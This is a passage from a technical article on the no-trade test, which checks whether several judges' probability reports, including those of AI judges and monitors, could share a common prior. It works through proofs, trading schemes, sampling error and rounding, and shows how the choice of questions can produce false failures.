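We still need to show that a table that satisfies every inequality has an answer key. Dawid and colleagues relied on older theorems about measures, and Arieli and colleagues mention that a network-flow argument also works. For a finite table, imagine pipes running from a source to a drain. A pipe runs from the source to each value x that A reports, with capacity equal to x times the number of questions on which A reports x. A pipe runs from each x to each value y that B reports, with capacity N(x, y), the number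 of questions on which A reports x and B reports y. A pipe runs from each y to the drain, with capacity equal to y times the number of questions on which B reports y.

If the network can carry enough to fill all the pipes at both ends, the flow from x to y is the number of true statements to assign to the questions with that pair. Every judge is then calibrated. By a standard theorem, the largest possible flow equals the smallest total capacity of any set of pipes whose removal would cut the source off from the drain. Consider the cut that leaves the values in S and T connected to the source. Its capacity is

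a(not S) + N(S, not T) + b(T),

where a(not S) is the total of A's reports outside S. This is at least the total of all A's reports exactly when N(S, not T) ≥ a(S) − b(T). So if the inequality holds for every S and T, no cut is too narrow, and the answer key exists.

### How much disagreement the inequality allows

In the simplest case, S and T contain every value. Both outer terms are then zero, so the judges must have the same average report. Two judges that answer the same questions and average 0.6 and 0.7 cannot both be calibrated, and no common prior fits them.

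Beyond that, the limits depend on how confident the judges are. Suppose each judge reports r on half of the questions and 1 − r on the other half, with r above 0.5. Arieli and colleagues show that the reports are feasible exactly when the judges match on at least a share 2r − 1 of the questions. At r = 0.9, they must match on 80 of 100 questions, just below the 82 expected for the judges with separate, independent checks. At r = 0.75, they need to match on only 50, so one judge's report can carry no information about the other's. At r = 2/3, they can give opposite reports on two thirds of the questions and still have a common prior.

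Burdzy and Pitman ask how often two judges can differ widely, whatever values they report. They prove that a gap of at least 1 − δ, with δ below 0.5, can occur on at most a share 2δ of the questions. The exact limit is 2δ/(1 + δ), which they prove for judges that use only two values each. For the general case they refer to a much longer proof by Burdzy and Pal. A gap of 0.8 or more can therefore occur on at most one third of the questions. Two judges could reach this limit on a set of 60 questions, of which 40 are true and 20 are false. Both report 0.8 on the 40 true questions. On 10 of the false ones A reports 0.8 and B reports 0, and on the other 10 A reports 0 and B reports 0.8. Each judge then reports 0.8 on 50 questions, of which 40, or 80%, are true.

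Under a common prior, the average gap between two judges' reports can reach 0.5, for instance if half of the statements are true, one judge always knows the answer and the other always reports 0.5. Correlation is not a reliable test for a common prior either, because the reports it allows can have any correlation above −1.

Some infeasible patterns are also hard to spot. The following example is from Arieli and colleagues, restated for 800 questions.

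| A reports | B reports | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.225 | 0.5 | 360 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 400 |
| 0.475 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.475 | 1 | 20 |

Both judges average 0.5, but their reports on the 40 statements in the last two rows conflict. If B is calibrated, exactly 20 of these statements are true, whereas if A is calibrated, 47.5% of them are, which is 19, so no answer key makes both judges calibrated. An examiner who compared only high reports with low ones would miss this, because A's report of 0.475 lies between its other two. Checking the inequality on intervals catches it. If S covers A's reports from 0.4 to 0.5 and T covers B's reports above 0.9, then a(S) − b(T) is 19 − 20 = −1, but N(not S, T) is 0. Checking intervals is not always enough, though, because Arieli and colleagues construct another infeasible distribution that satisfies the inequality for every pair of intervals.

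### Trading with any number of judges

The inequality also describes a way to make money by trading tickets on each question that pay 1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A ticket is worth 0.9 to a judge that reports 0.9. An outsider who sees both judges' reports sells a ticket to A at A's price whenever A's report is in S, and buys one from B at B's price whenever B's report is in T. Over all the questions, the outsider collects a(S) and pays b(T).

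Sometimes the outsider sells without buying, and then has to cover the ticket, at a cost of at most 1. This happens on N(S, not T) questions. When the outsider buys without selling, the spare ticket is worth at least 0. The outsider's total profit is therefore at least

a(S) − b(T) − N(S, not T),

whatever the true answers are. If the judges are calibrated, each of them breaks even over the whole set of questions, because it always trades at the price that its tickets turn out to be worth on average. The outsider must then break even too. A positive guaranteed profit is a contradiction, so it proves that no answer key exists.

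With more judges, each pair has to satisfy the two-judge inequality, but that isn't sufficient. Arieli and colleagues allow more flexible trading schemes. Let qᵢ(xᵢ) be the number of tickets that the outsider sells to judge i when it reports xᵢ. This number can be any fraction between −1 and 1, and a negative number means that the outsider buys. They prove that a joint distribution of reports is feasible exactly when every trading scheme satisfies

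average of [ Σ qᵢ(xᵢ)·xᵢ − max(0, Σ qᵢ(xᵢ)) ] ≤ 0,

where the sums cover the judges and the average covers the questions. The first term is the money that the outsider collects on a question. The second is the most that the outsider could have to pay out after selling more tickets than it bought.

For a finite table, this theorem follows from the linear program. If the program has no solution, Farkas' lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities, guarantees that we can multiply each calibration equation by some number and add the results to get an equation that is impossible to satisfy. There is one calibration equation for each judge i and value v, so we can write its multiplier as qᵢ(v). The right side of the sum is the amount that the outsider would collect by selling qᵢ(v) tickets to judge i at price v. On the left side, each φ(c) is multiplied by the net number of tickets sold, so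 the left side is largest when the answer key makes a statement true whenever the outsider has sold more tickets than it bought, and false otherwise. The sum is impossible to satisfy exactly when the amount collected exceeds this largest payout, so the multipliers are a profitable trading scheme, up to a change of scale.

### Three judges that pass in pairs and fail together

Could three judges share a prior if each judge's reports are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and carry no information about the others' reports?

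Any two of them could. One answer key that shows this marks the statement true exactly when the two reports add up to more than 1. If A reports 0.7, the statement is true when B reports more than 0.3, which happens 70% of the time. The same reasoning applies to A's other reports and to all of B's, so both judges are calibrated.

For all three, suppose the outsider sells a ticket to each judge that reports more than 2/3 and buys one from each judge that reports less than 1/3. Each judge reports more than 2/3 on a third of the questions, at an average price of 5/6, so the outsider collects 5/18 per question from these sales. It buys tickets on another third of the questions, at an average price of 1/6, so it pays 1/18 per question. The difference is 2/9 per question for each judge, or 6/9 for all three.

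To find the largest possible payout, call each report low, middle or high. There are 27 equally likely combinations.

| Tickets sold minus tickets bought | Combinations | Largest payout, added over these combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 or less | 17 | 0 |

The payouts add up to 15, so the outsider pays at most 15/27, or 5/9, per question. It collects 6/9, so it is sure to profit by at least 1/9 per question. The three judges have no common prior, although testing them two at a time would reveal nothing wrong.

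The scheme works because the outsider can buy from or sell to the same judge, depending on its report. Arieli and colleagues checked by computer that this can be necessary. In their example, each of three judges independently reports 3/14, 1/2 or 11/14 with equal probability. No scheme makes a profit if each judge may only buy or may only sell, one ticket at a time. But if the outsider applies the scheme from the previous example to the lowest and highest reports, it collects 4/7 per question and again pays out at most 5/9.

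They also prove that for any kind of report that varies at all, the joint distribution is infeasible if enough judges' reports are statistically independent. By their formula, 26 judges are enough when each reports 0.6 on half of the questions and 0.4 on the rest. These judges are barely informative, but if each were calibrated, their reports would all lean slightly towards the truth, and in a large panel this would make the reports correlated. Independence given the truth, which panel designers usually want, does not conflict with a common prior in this way.

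### Questions with more than two answers

Many judges choose among several grades, such as "correct", "partly correct" and "wrong", and can report a probability for each. *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Morris, 2020) extends the condition to such reports and shows how it follows from the older theorem about bets.

He adds the outsider to the older model as an agent with no private information. This agent has only one cell, so its posterior is its prior, and any common prior must be the outsider's. He then allows only bets that pay each judge according to its own report and the right answer. A judge's beliefs about the other judges' evidence then no longer affect which bets it accepts, so the examiner doesn't need to know those beliefs. A further step removes the examiner's need to know the right answers.

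In the resulting condition, f is a judge's list of probabilities, one for each possible answer, and the outsider offers bets that are fair by these probabilities. If a judge reports 0.6 for "correct", 0.3 for "partly correct" and 0.1 for "wrong", a bet that pays it 1, −1 and −3 in the three cases is fair, because 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Let xᵢ(fᵢ, θ) be the payment to judge i when it reports fᵢ and the right answer is θ. The joint distribution of reports is feasible exactly when every scheme of fair bets satisfies

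average of [ max over θ of Σ xᵢ(fᵢ, θ) ] ≥ 0.

If some scheme makes this average negative, the judges lose money as a group even when the right answer to every question is the one most favorable to them. In the linear program, the unknown for each combination of reports becomes a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer, that add up to 1.

With two possible answers, every fair bet amounts to buying or selling some number of tickets. A judge that reports x and buys q tickets gains q(1 − x) if the statement is true and loses qx if it is false. Substituting these payments into Morris's condition gives the condition that Arieli and colleagues found.

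## Running the test on a table of reports

To run the no-trade test, an examiner collects reports from two or more judges on the same questions, counts how often each combination of reports occurs, and uses a solver to look for an answer key that makes every judge calibrated. If no such key exists, the solver can find the trading scheme that earns the outsider the most. The main difficulty in practice is that a finite sample of rounded reports almost never satisfies the calibration equations exactly, even when the judges share a prior.

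### Collecting the reports

The judges should answer separately, and the questions should be of one kind, such as whether a patch fixes a bug, because mixing kinds can hide a failure. Judges that report only 0.9 or 0.1 can disagree on at most 20% of questions if they share a prior. If they disagree on 30% of the questions about security and 10% of an equal number about style, they disagree on exactly 20% overall and pass. Mixing can't make judges with a common prior fail, because any mixture of feasible distributions is also feasible, as Burdzy and Pitman note.

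The examiner then sorts each judge's reports into bins, so that each combination of bins occurs often enough to count. Each bin's value should be the average of the reports in it, not the midpoint. *Maximal Spread of Coherent Distributions* (Cichomski, 2020) shows that replacing reports with bin averages keeps a feasible distribution feasible. A judge calibrated at every value in a bin is also calibrated at the bin's average.

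Wide bins can also hide failures. In the infeasible 800-question example, A reported 0.225, 0.475 or 0.75 and B reported 0, 0.5 or 1. If the examiner uses two bins, one for reports up to 0.5 and one for higher reports, A's values become 0.25 and 0.75, B's become about 0.487 and 1, and an answer key can match both judges' values. In that key, the true statements are the 20 in B's upper bin, 80 of the other 380 in A's lower bin, and 300 of the 400 in A's upper bin. Narrow bins avoid this problem but leave few questions in each combination of bins. Ten bins per judge give 100 combinations for two judges and 1,000 for three.

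### A worked case

Suppose two judges answer 200 questions. Each reports 0.9 on 100 of them and 0.1 on the other 100, and their reports combine as follows.

| | B reports 0.9 | B reports 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reports 0.9 | 70 | 30 |
| A reports 0.1 | 30 | 70 |

Counting errors shows that these two judges can't both be calibrated. If A is calibrated, it is on the wrong side for 10 of the questions on which it reports 0.9 and 10 of those on which it reports 0.1, which makes 20 errors. If B is calibrated, it also makes 20. Whenever the judges disagree, one of them is on the wrong side, so 40 errors can account for at most 40 disagreements, or 20% of the questions. The judges disagree on 60, or 30%.

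The linear program leads to the same contradiction. If A is calibrated, 90 of the 100 statements on which it reports 0.9 are true. B reports 0.9 on only 70 of those 100 statements and 0.1 on the other 30, so at least 20 of those 30 must be true. But if B is calibrated, only 10 of all the statements on which it reports 0.1 are true.

The same count explains why Arieli and colleagues require judges who report r or 1 − r to match on at least a share 2r − 1 of the questions. Each judge is on the wrong side for a share 1 − r, so they can disagree on at most 2(1 − r). Here they match on 0.7 of the questions, below the required 0.8.

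The outsider can make money from these judges. It sells a ticket to A whenever A reports 0.9, which brings in 90 over the 200 questions. It buys one from B whenever B reports 0.1, which costs 10. On 70 questions it sells without buying, and may have to pay out 1 on each. It therefore keeps at least 90 − 10 − 70 = 10, or 0.05 per question, whatever the true answers are.

It can do better by also selling to B at 0.9 and buying from A at 0.1.

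| Reports | Questions | Collected per question | Largest payout per question | Guaranteed profit per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both 0.9 | 70 | 1.8 | 2 | −0.2 |
| One 0.9, one 0.1 | 60 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both 0.1 | 70 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The total is now 20, or 0.10 per question. In general, this scheme guarantees a profit per question equal to the disagreement rate minus 0.2, so for these judges the trading argument and the count of errors are the same test.

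No scheme that trades at most one ticket with each judge per statement can guarantee a profit of more than 0.10 per statement. For any answer key, we can count the true statements at each value a judge reports and find the difference between that count and the number calibration requires. By the duality theorem for linear programs, the largest guaranteed total profit equals the smallest sum of these differences that any key can achieve. One of the best keys marks as true all 70 statements on which both judges report 0.9, none of the 70 on which both report 0.1, and half of each group of 30 on which they disagree. Then 85 statements are true where each judge reports 0.9, instead of 90, and 15 are true where it reports 0.1, instead of 10. The four differences of 5 add up to 20, which is 0.10 for each of the 200 statements.

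The profit therefore measures how far the reports are from any calibrated pattern. Judging by the key in this case, judges with the same table would pass if they reported 0.85 and 0.15 instead.

### Quick limits

An examiner can check a few simpler limits without a solver. Meeting all of them is necessary but not sufficient for the judges to share a prior.

The covariance of the reports is the average of (A's report − A's average) × (B's report − B's average). Arieli and colleagues prove that it is at least −1/32 when the prior is 1/2, so the correlation can come close to −1 only if the reports vary little. Burdzy and Pitman prove that the average gap between two judges' reports is at most 2p(1 − p), where p is the prior.

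For δ below 1/2, the examiner can also use the limit of 2δ/(1 + δ) on how often a gap of 1 − δ or more occurs. *Contradictory predictions* (Burdzy and Pal, 2019) proves the general case by gradually reducing the number of different values each judge reports until only the two-value case is left.

The worked case passes all three checks.

| Check | Limit | Worked case | Disagreement rate it allows for reports of 0.9 and 0.1 |
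| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariance | at least −0.031 | 0.064 | 60% |
| Average gap | at most 0.5 | 0.24 | 62.5% |
| Share of questions with a gap of 0.8 or more | at most 33.3% | 30% | 33.3% |
| Full test | 20% disagreement | 30% disagreement | 20% |

These limits are loose because they must hold for every set of values the judges might report. In the earlier example that reached the limit on large gaps, the judges reported only 0.8 and 0. A calibrated judge is never wrong when it reports 0, but it is wrong a tenth of the time when it reports 0.1. The full test uses the values the judges actually reported.

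Burdzy and Pitman give another check for any single pair of reports, x from A and y from B. It covers the questions on which A reports x or B reports y, or both. The gap between x and y can be no larger than the share of these questions on which only one of the two reports occurs. In the worked case, A reports 0.9 or B reports 0.1 on 170 questions, and both reports occur on 30, which leaves 140 with only one. The gap can therefore be as large as 140/170, or about 0.82, and the actual gap is 0.8. Each kind of disagreement passes this check by itself, and the contradiction appears only when the examiner considers both kinds together.

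*Contradictory predictions with multiple agents* (Cichomski and Osękowski, 2022) extends the limit on large gaps to larger panels and gives a second proof for two judges. With n judges and g above 1/2, the highest and lowest reports can differ by g or more on at most a share n(1 − g)/(2 − g) of the questions. A gap of 0.8 or more can occur on half of the questions with three judges and on all of them with six, so this check is useless for large panels.

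### Sampling error

The theorems concern long-run frequencies, but the examiner sees only a sample. Judges whose long-run disagreement rate is exactly 20% will disagree more than 20% of the time in some samples.

For 200 questions, the standard error of the disagreement rate at the limit is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or about 0.028. The observed rate of 30% is about 3.5 standard errors above the limit, and judges at the limit would disagree on 60 or more questions in about 1 of every 2,000 samples. If there were 9 disagreements in 30 questions, the rate would also be 30%, but judges at the limit would disagree on 9 or more about 13% of the time.

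A small sample also makes real failures hard to detect. To wrongly fail judges at the limit no more than 5% of the time, an examiner using 30 questions must set the threshold for failure at 11 or more disagreements. Judges whose true disagreement rate is 30% would reach 11 only about 27% of the time. The following table shows about how many questions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a failure under the same 5% rule.

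| True disagreement rate | Questions needed |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 110 |
| 25% | 420 |
| 22% | 2,500 |

These figures assume that the questions are independent. If the 200 questions cover 20 programs, with ten questions each, a judge that misunderstands one program may get all ten of its questions wrong. If answers about the same program have a correlation of 0.2, the standard formula for clustered samples makes the 200 questions equivalent to about 71 independent ones. A disagreement rate of 30% is then only about 2.1 standard errors above the limit.

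Because of sampling error, the examiner also can't fail the judges just because the linear program has no solution on the raw counts. The judges with separate, independent checks, whose expected disagreement rate is 18%, share a prior by construction. Yet in samples of 200 questions, the program has no solution about 95% of the time, usually because one judge happens to report 0.9 slightly more often than the other. The judges' averages then differ, so an outsider can make a small profit by selling to the judge with the higher average and buying from the other on every question.

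One remedy is to split the questions at random into two halves. The examiner finds the most profitable trading scheme on the first half and then applies it, unchanged, to the second. For each question in the second half, the examiner subtracts the largest possible payout from the money collected, then applies an ordinary one-sided test to the average of these differences. If the judges share a prior, no scheme has a positive guaranteed profit in the long run, so this average should exceed zero only by chance. The method works for any number of judges, although a panel with many bins makes it easier to find a scheme that fits only the noise in the first half.

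Splitting reduces the power of the test. If the worked case has 30 disagreements in each half and the solver finds the two-way scheme, the profit on the second half is again 0.10 per question. But this is only about 2.5 standard errors above zero, and judges at the limit would do as badly about 1% of the time. The examiner can swap the halves and run the test again, as long as they double the smaller of the two probabilities to allow for the second attempt.

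Another remedy uses all the data. Cichomski and Osękowski (2023), in *Coherent Distributions on the Square*, split the frequency of each combination into a true part and a false part. Across all combinations in which a given judge reports x, the total true part multiplied by 1 − x must equal the total false part multiplied by x. The examiner then checks whether any set of non-negative numbers satisfies these linear equations, whose coefficients are known.

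Fang, Shaikh and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Large-Scale Linear Systems with Known Coefficients*, provide a test for problems of this form when the frequencies are estimated from a sample. They measure the largest violation with a linear program, then repeat a similar calculation on many resampled versions of the data to find how large a violation chance could produce. In large samples, the test wrongly rejects no more often than the examiner has chosen to allow. They also supply R software for it.

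Their theory requires the square of the number of equations to be small compared with the sample size. The worked case needs only 8 equations, one for each of the four combinations and one for each value each judge reports. Ten bins per judge would need 120 equations, whose square is 14,400, so a few hundred questions would not be nearly enough.

### Rounded reports

So far we have taken a report of 0.9 to mean exactly 0.9. A judge that rounds to the nearest tenth might report 0.9 for any probability between 0.85 and 0.95, which is enough to change the result of the worked case. If the true values were 0.85 and 0.15, the judges could share a prior and still disagree on 30% of the questions, as they do here.

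If the judges round to the nearest 0.05 instead, a reported 0.9 could have been as low as 0.875 before rounding, and the limit is 25%. Their 60 disagreements in 200 questions still exceed it, but only by about 1.6 standard errors.

Language models seem to prefer a few values near the top of the scale. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and two older models gave the probability that the man in a scenario was the pilot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers averaged about 93%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and GPT-4o's averaged about 87%, with a standard deviation of 6 to 7 points. People's answers averaged about 77%, with a standard deviation of 14 to 16 points. When the models were told that a male character had talked to air traffic control, their median answers were 100% and 99%.

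The examiner can allow for rounding by replacing each calibration equation with a range. For example, among the statements for which a judge reports 0.9, between 85% and 95% must be true according to the answer key. The problem is still a linear program. In trading terms, the outsider has to sell at the bottom of the range and buy at the top, so a scheme that depends on rounding no longer makes a profit.

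This matters most for reports of 0 and 1. If the examiner takes a report of 1 literally, every statement given a 1 must be true, and the table becomes infeasible if another judge reports 0 on even one of them. Treating a report of 1 as a range from 0.95 to 1 avoids this.

Ranges do not help if the judges hardly vary their reports. When one judge reports 0.95 on nearly every question and another reports 0.9, the examiner can check little beyond whether their averages could be equal. The examiner may need to choose questions that vary more in difficulty, or statements that are false more often.

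### Published tests and their use on AI judges

Economists have developed other tests for several forecasters, but the best-known ones require the true answers. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) propose *cross-calibration*, which checks each forecaster's accuracy separately for every combination of forecasts. If one forecaster gives a 40% chance of rising unemployment whenever another gives 30%, unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so at least one forecaster must fail the test.

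Feinberg and Stewart prove that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes in the long run. A forecaster who doesn't know them fails when tested alongside one who does, unless the true process belongs to a set that is small in a technical sense. They note that failure would become likely within a finite time, but their main theorems are about infinitely long sequences.

Cross-calibration is also too strict for judges with private information. The judges with separate, independent checks share a prior and have made no mistake, but both would fail because half of the answers on which they split 0.9 to 0.1 are correct. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gives a test that can identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities, to any desired precision within a fixed time. The test compares how likely each expert's forecasts made the observed outcomes,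 so it needs the answers too.

Consistency checks on language models don't need an answer key. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests whether a model's probabilities obey rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. It allows for noise by treating each stated probability as a true value plus a random error, and counts a violation only if it is larger than such errors would explain. These checks apply to one forecaster at a time, so they can't detect a conflict between two judges that are each consistent.

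Of the tests run on AI judges, Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm is the most similar to the no-trade test, but it uses verdicts instead of probabilities. The examiner chooses a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key would give every judge at least that accuracy. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) describes a yes-or-no version for three language models that graded another model's arithmetic.

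*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies a three-grade version of the test to 25 pairs of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. GPT-4 and the benchmark's authors each decided whether answer a was better, answer b was better, or the two were tied. One grader gave these verdicts 5, 10 and 10 times, and the other gave them 4, 18 and 3 times. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off for any required accuracy above 46% on every verdict.

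That figure appears to be wrong. Suppose the correct verdict was a for 6 pairs, b for 15 and a tie for 4. The first grader could have been right on 5 of the 6, 10 of the 15 and all 4 ties, and the second on 4 of the 6, all 15 and 3 of the 4 ties. This is also consistent with the published counts of how the graders' verdicts combine. Both graders could therefore have been right at least two thirds of the time on each type of verdict, so an alarm set at 50% should not have gone off.

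When judges report probabilities, the examiner doesn't have to choose a required accuracy, because a judge should be right 90% of the time when it reports 0.9. But as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of the full no-trade test on AI judges' probabilities.

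## What passing or failing shows about the judges' priors

In the worked case, two judges disagreed on 30% of their questions, when calibrated judges with those reports can disagree on at most 20%. This does not establish that their priors differ, because the linear program only tests whether some answer key would make both judges calibrated, and such a key does not always exist for judges who share a prior. Finding one would not establish that they share a prior either.

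A common prior guarantees a pass only if each judge reports exactly its posterior and each kind of question occurs as often as the prior predicts. The second condition follows from Morris's version of the theorem, in which any common prior must also be the outsider's. The outsider's prior includes how often each combination of reports occurs, so the judges' prior must match those observed frequencies.

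### Judges that share a prior and fail

Suppose judges A and B share a prior of 0.5 for every statement. A's evidence favors the correct answer 90% of the time and B's 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and both judges know all this. Both update correctly, so A reports 0.9 or 0.1 and B reports 0.6 or 0.4. An examiner gives them 1,000 statements, of which only 100 are true.

| | Questions | True statements | Share true |
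| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A reports 0.9 | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| A reports 0.1 | 820 | 10 | 1.2% |
| B reports 0.6 | 420 | 60 | 14% |
| B reports 0.4 | 580 | 40 | 6.9% |

A's reports average 0.244 and B's average 0.484. If A were calibrated, 244 of the statements would be true, and if B were calibrated, 484 would be, so no answer key could make both calibrated. An outsider who buys a ticket from A and sells one to B on every question is guaranteed an average profit of 0.24 per question.

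Both judges are wrong about the *base rate*, the share of the statements that are true. Their averages differ because B has weaker evidence, so its reports stay closer to the mistaken base rate of 0.5.

If B's evidence were as good as A's, the test would not detect the same mistake. On average, both judges would report 0.9 on 90 questions and 0.1 on 730. On the other 180, one would report 0.9 and the other 0.1, with each judge giving the higher report on 90. Both would be calibrated under an answer key that marked as true all of the first 90, 10 of the 730, and 72 from each group of 90 on which they disagree. The judges therefore pass, although only half of the statements to which they give 0.9 are actually true.

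A Bayesian judge can't find this mistake by examining its own beliefs. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid proves that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability and learns each outcome before making the next forecast is certain that he will be calibrated in the long run, whatever his prior is. Whether he is actually calibrated depends on how well his prior fits the world.

Feedback can correct a wrong base rate if the prior allows for the right one. In one of Dawid's examples, the forecaster starts by treating every base rate as equally likely. After seeing n outcomes, r of them true, he gives the next statement a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2). That is 0.5 before any outcomes, and 11/102, or about 0.11, after 100 outcomes of which 10 were true.

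Judges that work without an answer key get no such feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, report that a forecaster without feedback expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if he regards the events as independent. A judge unsure of the base rate of true statements does not regard the statements as independent, because learning that one is true would raise its estimate of the base rate.

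As a result, judges who share a prior can fail the no-trade test. Suppose A and B both treat every base rate as equally likely, and each assesses every statement separately. In a large batch with base rate θ, their average reports are 0.18 + 0.64θ for A and 0.48 + 0.04θ for B, which are equal only when θ is 1/2. Under their shared prior, A and B should therefore expect to fail on almost any large batch. They pass if the examiner pools many batches whose base rates average 1/2.

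An examiner can look for a shared mistake about the base rate without knowing which statements are true. The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' rule, changing the prior multiplies the odds of every posterior by the same factor. Moving from a base rate of 50% to one of 10% divides all the odds by 9. A's reports of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.5 and 0.012, and B's reports of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.143 and 0.069. Both judges then average 0.1, and the adjusted reports pass. The examiner can try a range of base rates, but being free to choose the base rate also makes it easier for judges with some other fault to pass.

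Judges can also fail because their reports are partly random. Two copies of one language model have the same prior, but a model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the copies can give different numbers for the same question. In an extreme case, each copy reports 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, whatever the question. The copies then match half of the time, but the rule that Arieli and colleagues proved requires them to match at least 80% of the time.

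Averaging repeated reports removes this failure. If the examiner asks each copy 100 times per question, the averages have a standard deviation of 0.04 around 0.5. Both copies then average about 0.5 on every question and pass, although they are no better at telling true statements from false ones than before.

Models with milder randomness in their reports can pass the test. Suppose a model's underlying probabilities are correct, at 0.7 for half of the statements and 0.3 for the rest, but it randomly reports each one 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. Its reports are then 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. Only 70% of the statements it gives 0.9 are true, and 30% of those it gives 0.1, so it looks overconfident. Two copies of this model still pass, because they disagree too little to rule out every answer key.

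Something similar seems to happen with people. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, point out that random errors near the ends of a confidence scale can go in only one direction, which by itself makes people who feel certain look overconfident. Their model of such errors, fitted to almost 40,000 answers to general-knowledge questions, reproduced the calibration curve with a typical error of about three percentage points.

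### Judges that pass with different priors or the same mistake

Suppose A believes that every coin in a box is fair, while B believes that each coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. For each coin, the examiner asks how likely the first toss is to land heads. Both judges report 0.5 every time, so both are calibrated if half of the tosses in the answer key land heads. They pass, although after seeing the first toss of a coin, B would be certain that the next toss will match it and A would still give heads a probability of 0.5.

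Now the examiner shows both judges the first toss and asks about the second. A still reports 0.5, while B reports 1 after heads and 0 after tails. If the coins are fair, B is wrong half the time. The judges still pass, because the same reports could come from a judge whose private information gives the answer to every question.

Here the examiner knows that B has no private information, since both judges saw the same toss and nothing else. Agents with the same prior and the same evidence must have the same posterior, so if both judges updated correctly and their posteriors still differ, a single coin is enough to show that their priors differ. By controlling the evidence, the examiner can find a difference that they could not find from any table of reports.

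This requires some equivalent of a second toss, and there may not be one. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein compare two accounts of the weather in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022). In one, the chance of rain is 1/2 every day. In the other, God picked the rainy days at random before the start of time, so the chance of rain on any given day is either 0 or 1. No weather record could distinguish these accounts, because each day happens only once.

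Many statements AI judges assess also have only one outcome, since a given patch either fixes the bug or doesn't. But the examiner can tell both judges that one patch by a coding agent was correct, then ask about the agent's next patch. The judges may give very different probabilities even if both began at 0.5.

Judges that make the same mistake also pass. If two judges report 0.99 for every statement, an answer key that marks 99 out of 100 as true makes both calibrated, even if only 60 are actually true. Judges whose reports are identical on every question can never fail, because the answer key can give each statement a chance of being true equal to the shared report. Researchers have also measured similar but not identical errors in panels of AI judges, and the test can miss these in the same way.

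The examiner can catch the crudest shared mistakes by asking one judge about each statement and the other about its negation. If the second judge gives 0.99 to "this answer is incorrect", that counts as giving 0.01 to "this answer is correct", so two judges that always report 0.99 would fail badly. But judges that misread the evidence in the same way would still pass, and the examiner would have to check statements against the truth to find the error. A few checks may be enough, because if 99% of the statements were true, a random sample of 20 would contain two or more false ones less than 2% of the time.

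### How the choice of questions produces failures

The judges with separate, independent checks share a prior and are calibrated. On 100 answers, they are expected to agree on 82 and disagree on 18. Suppose a company records only the disagreements, which it sends to a human reviewer. An examiner who uses those records will find that the judges gave opposite reports on all 18 answers, which is the most clearly infeasible pattern.

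A much smaller distortion is enough to push the disagreement rate above the 20% limit. On 1,000 answers, these judges are expected to agree on 820 and disagree on 180, so the rate exceeds 20% if the records leave out more than 100 of the agreements.

Choosing questions by one judge's reports also causes failures. Some monitoring systems choose cases this way, using a cheap monitor to decide which ones an expensive monitor will see. Suppose B sees only the answers to which A gives 0.9, and B doesn't know this. Out of 50 such answers, B reports 0.9 on 41 and 0.1 on 9. If A is calibrated, 45 of the 50 are correct, and if B is calibrated, about 38 are. Half of the answers to which B gives 0.1 are actually correct, because all of them have already passed A's tests.

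By Dawid's theorem, a forecaster expects to be calibrated on any set of days chosen using only what he knew when he made each forecast. Someone who chose days by their weather could pick only the dry ones and make a well-calibrated forecaster look wrong. B's report contains evidence about the answer that A lacks, so choosing questions by B's report is partly choosing them by their answers. An examiner can safely draw questions at random or select them by something every judge saw, such as the programming language of a patch.

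The psychologists Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbolting measured how much the choice of questions affects the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. They gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, each with two possible answers. The students' confidence averaged 66.7%, but only 52.9% of their answers were correct. The same students also answered 300 questions about which of two West German cities had more inhabitants. These questions covered every pair from a random sample of 25 of the country's 65 large cities. The students' confidence averaged 70.8%, and 71.7% of their answers were correct.

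Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 of the city questions that were as hard for the students as the general-knowledge ones, and the students were overconfident on those too. Whether the same students were overconfident or accurate on average therefore depended on how the experimenters had chosen the questions, not on the subject of the questions.

Critics objected that the random samples in such studies were easier, since overconfidence usually grows with difficulty. Juslin and colleagues reviewed the research on general-knowledge questions and found a difference between selected and random samples that difficulty did not explain. AI judges could show the same effect if benchmark makers keep only the questions that earlier models got wrong.

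### Finding the judge at fault

Once the examiner has ruled out these causes, at least one judge must be miscalibrated, but the reports don't show which. Any one of them could be calibrated, since a single judge's reports always pass the test. The table in the worked case fits equally well whether A is calibrated and B overconfident or the reverse.

Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm for verdicts has the same limit. He also suggests treating any proposed answer key as one more judge, because its labels may be wrong. In MT-Bench, human graders agree with each other only about 80% of the time.

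An examiner who removes judges one at a time to find out why a panel failed can blame the wrong judge. Suppose 60% of the statements are true, two judges always report 0.99, and a third is calibrated. The panel passes if the examiner removes the third judge and fails if the examiner removes either of the others, so the only calibrated judge appears to have caused the failure.

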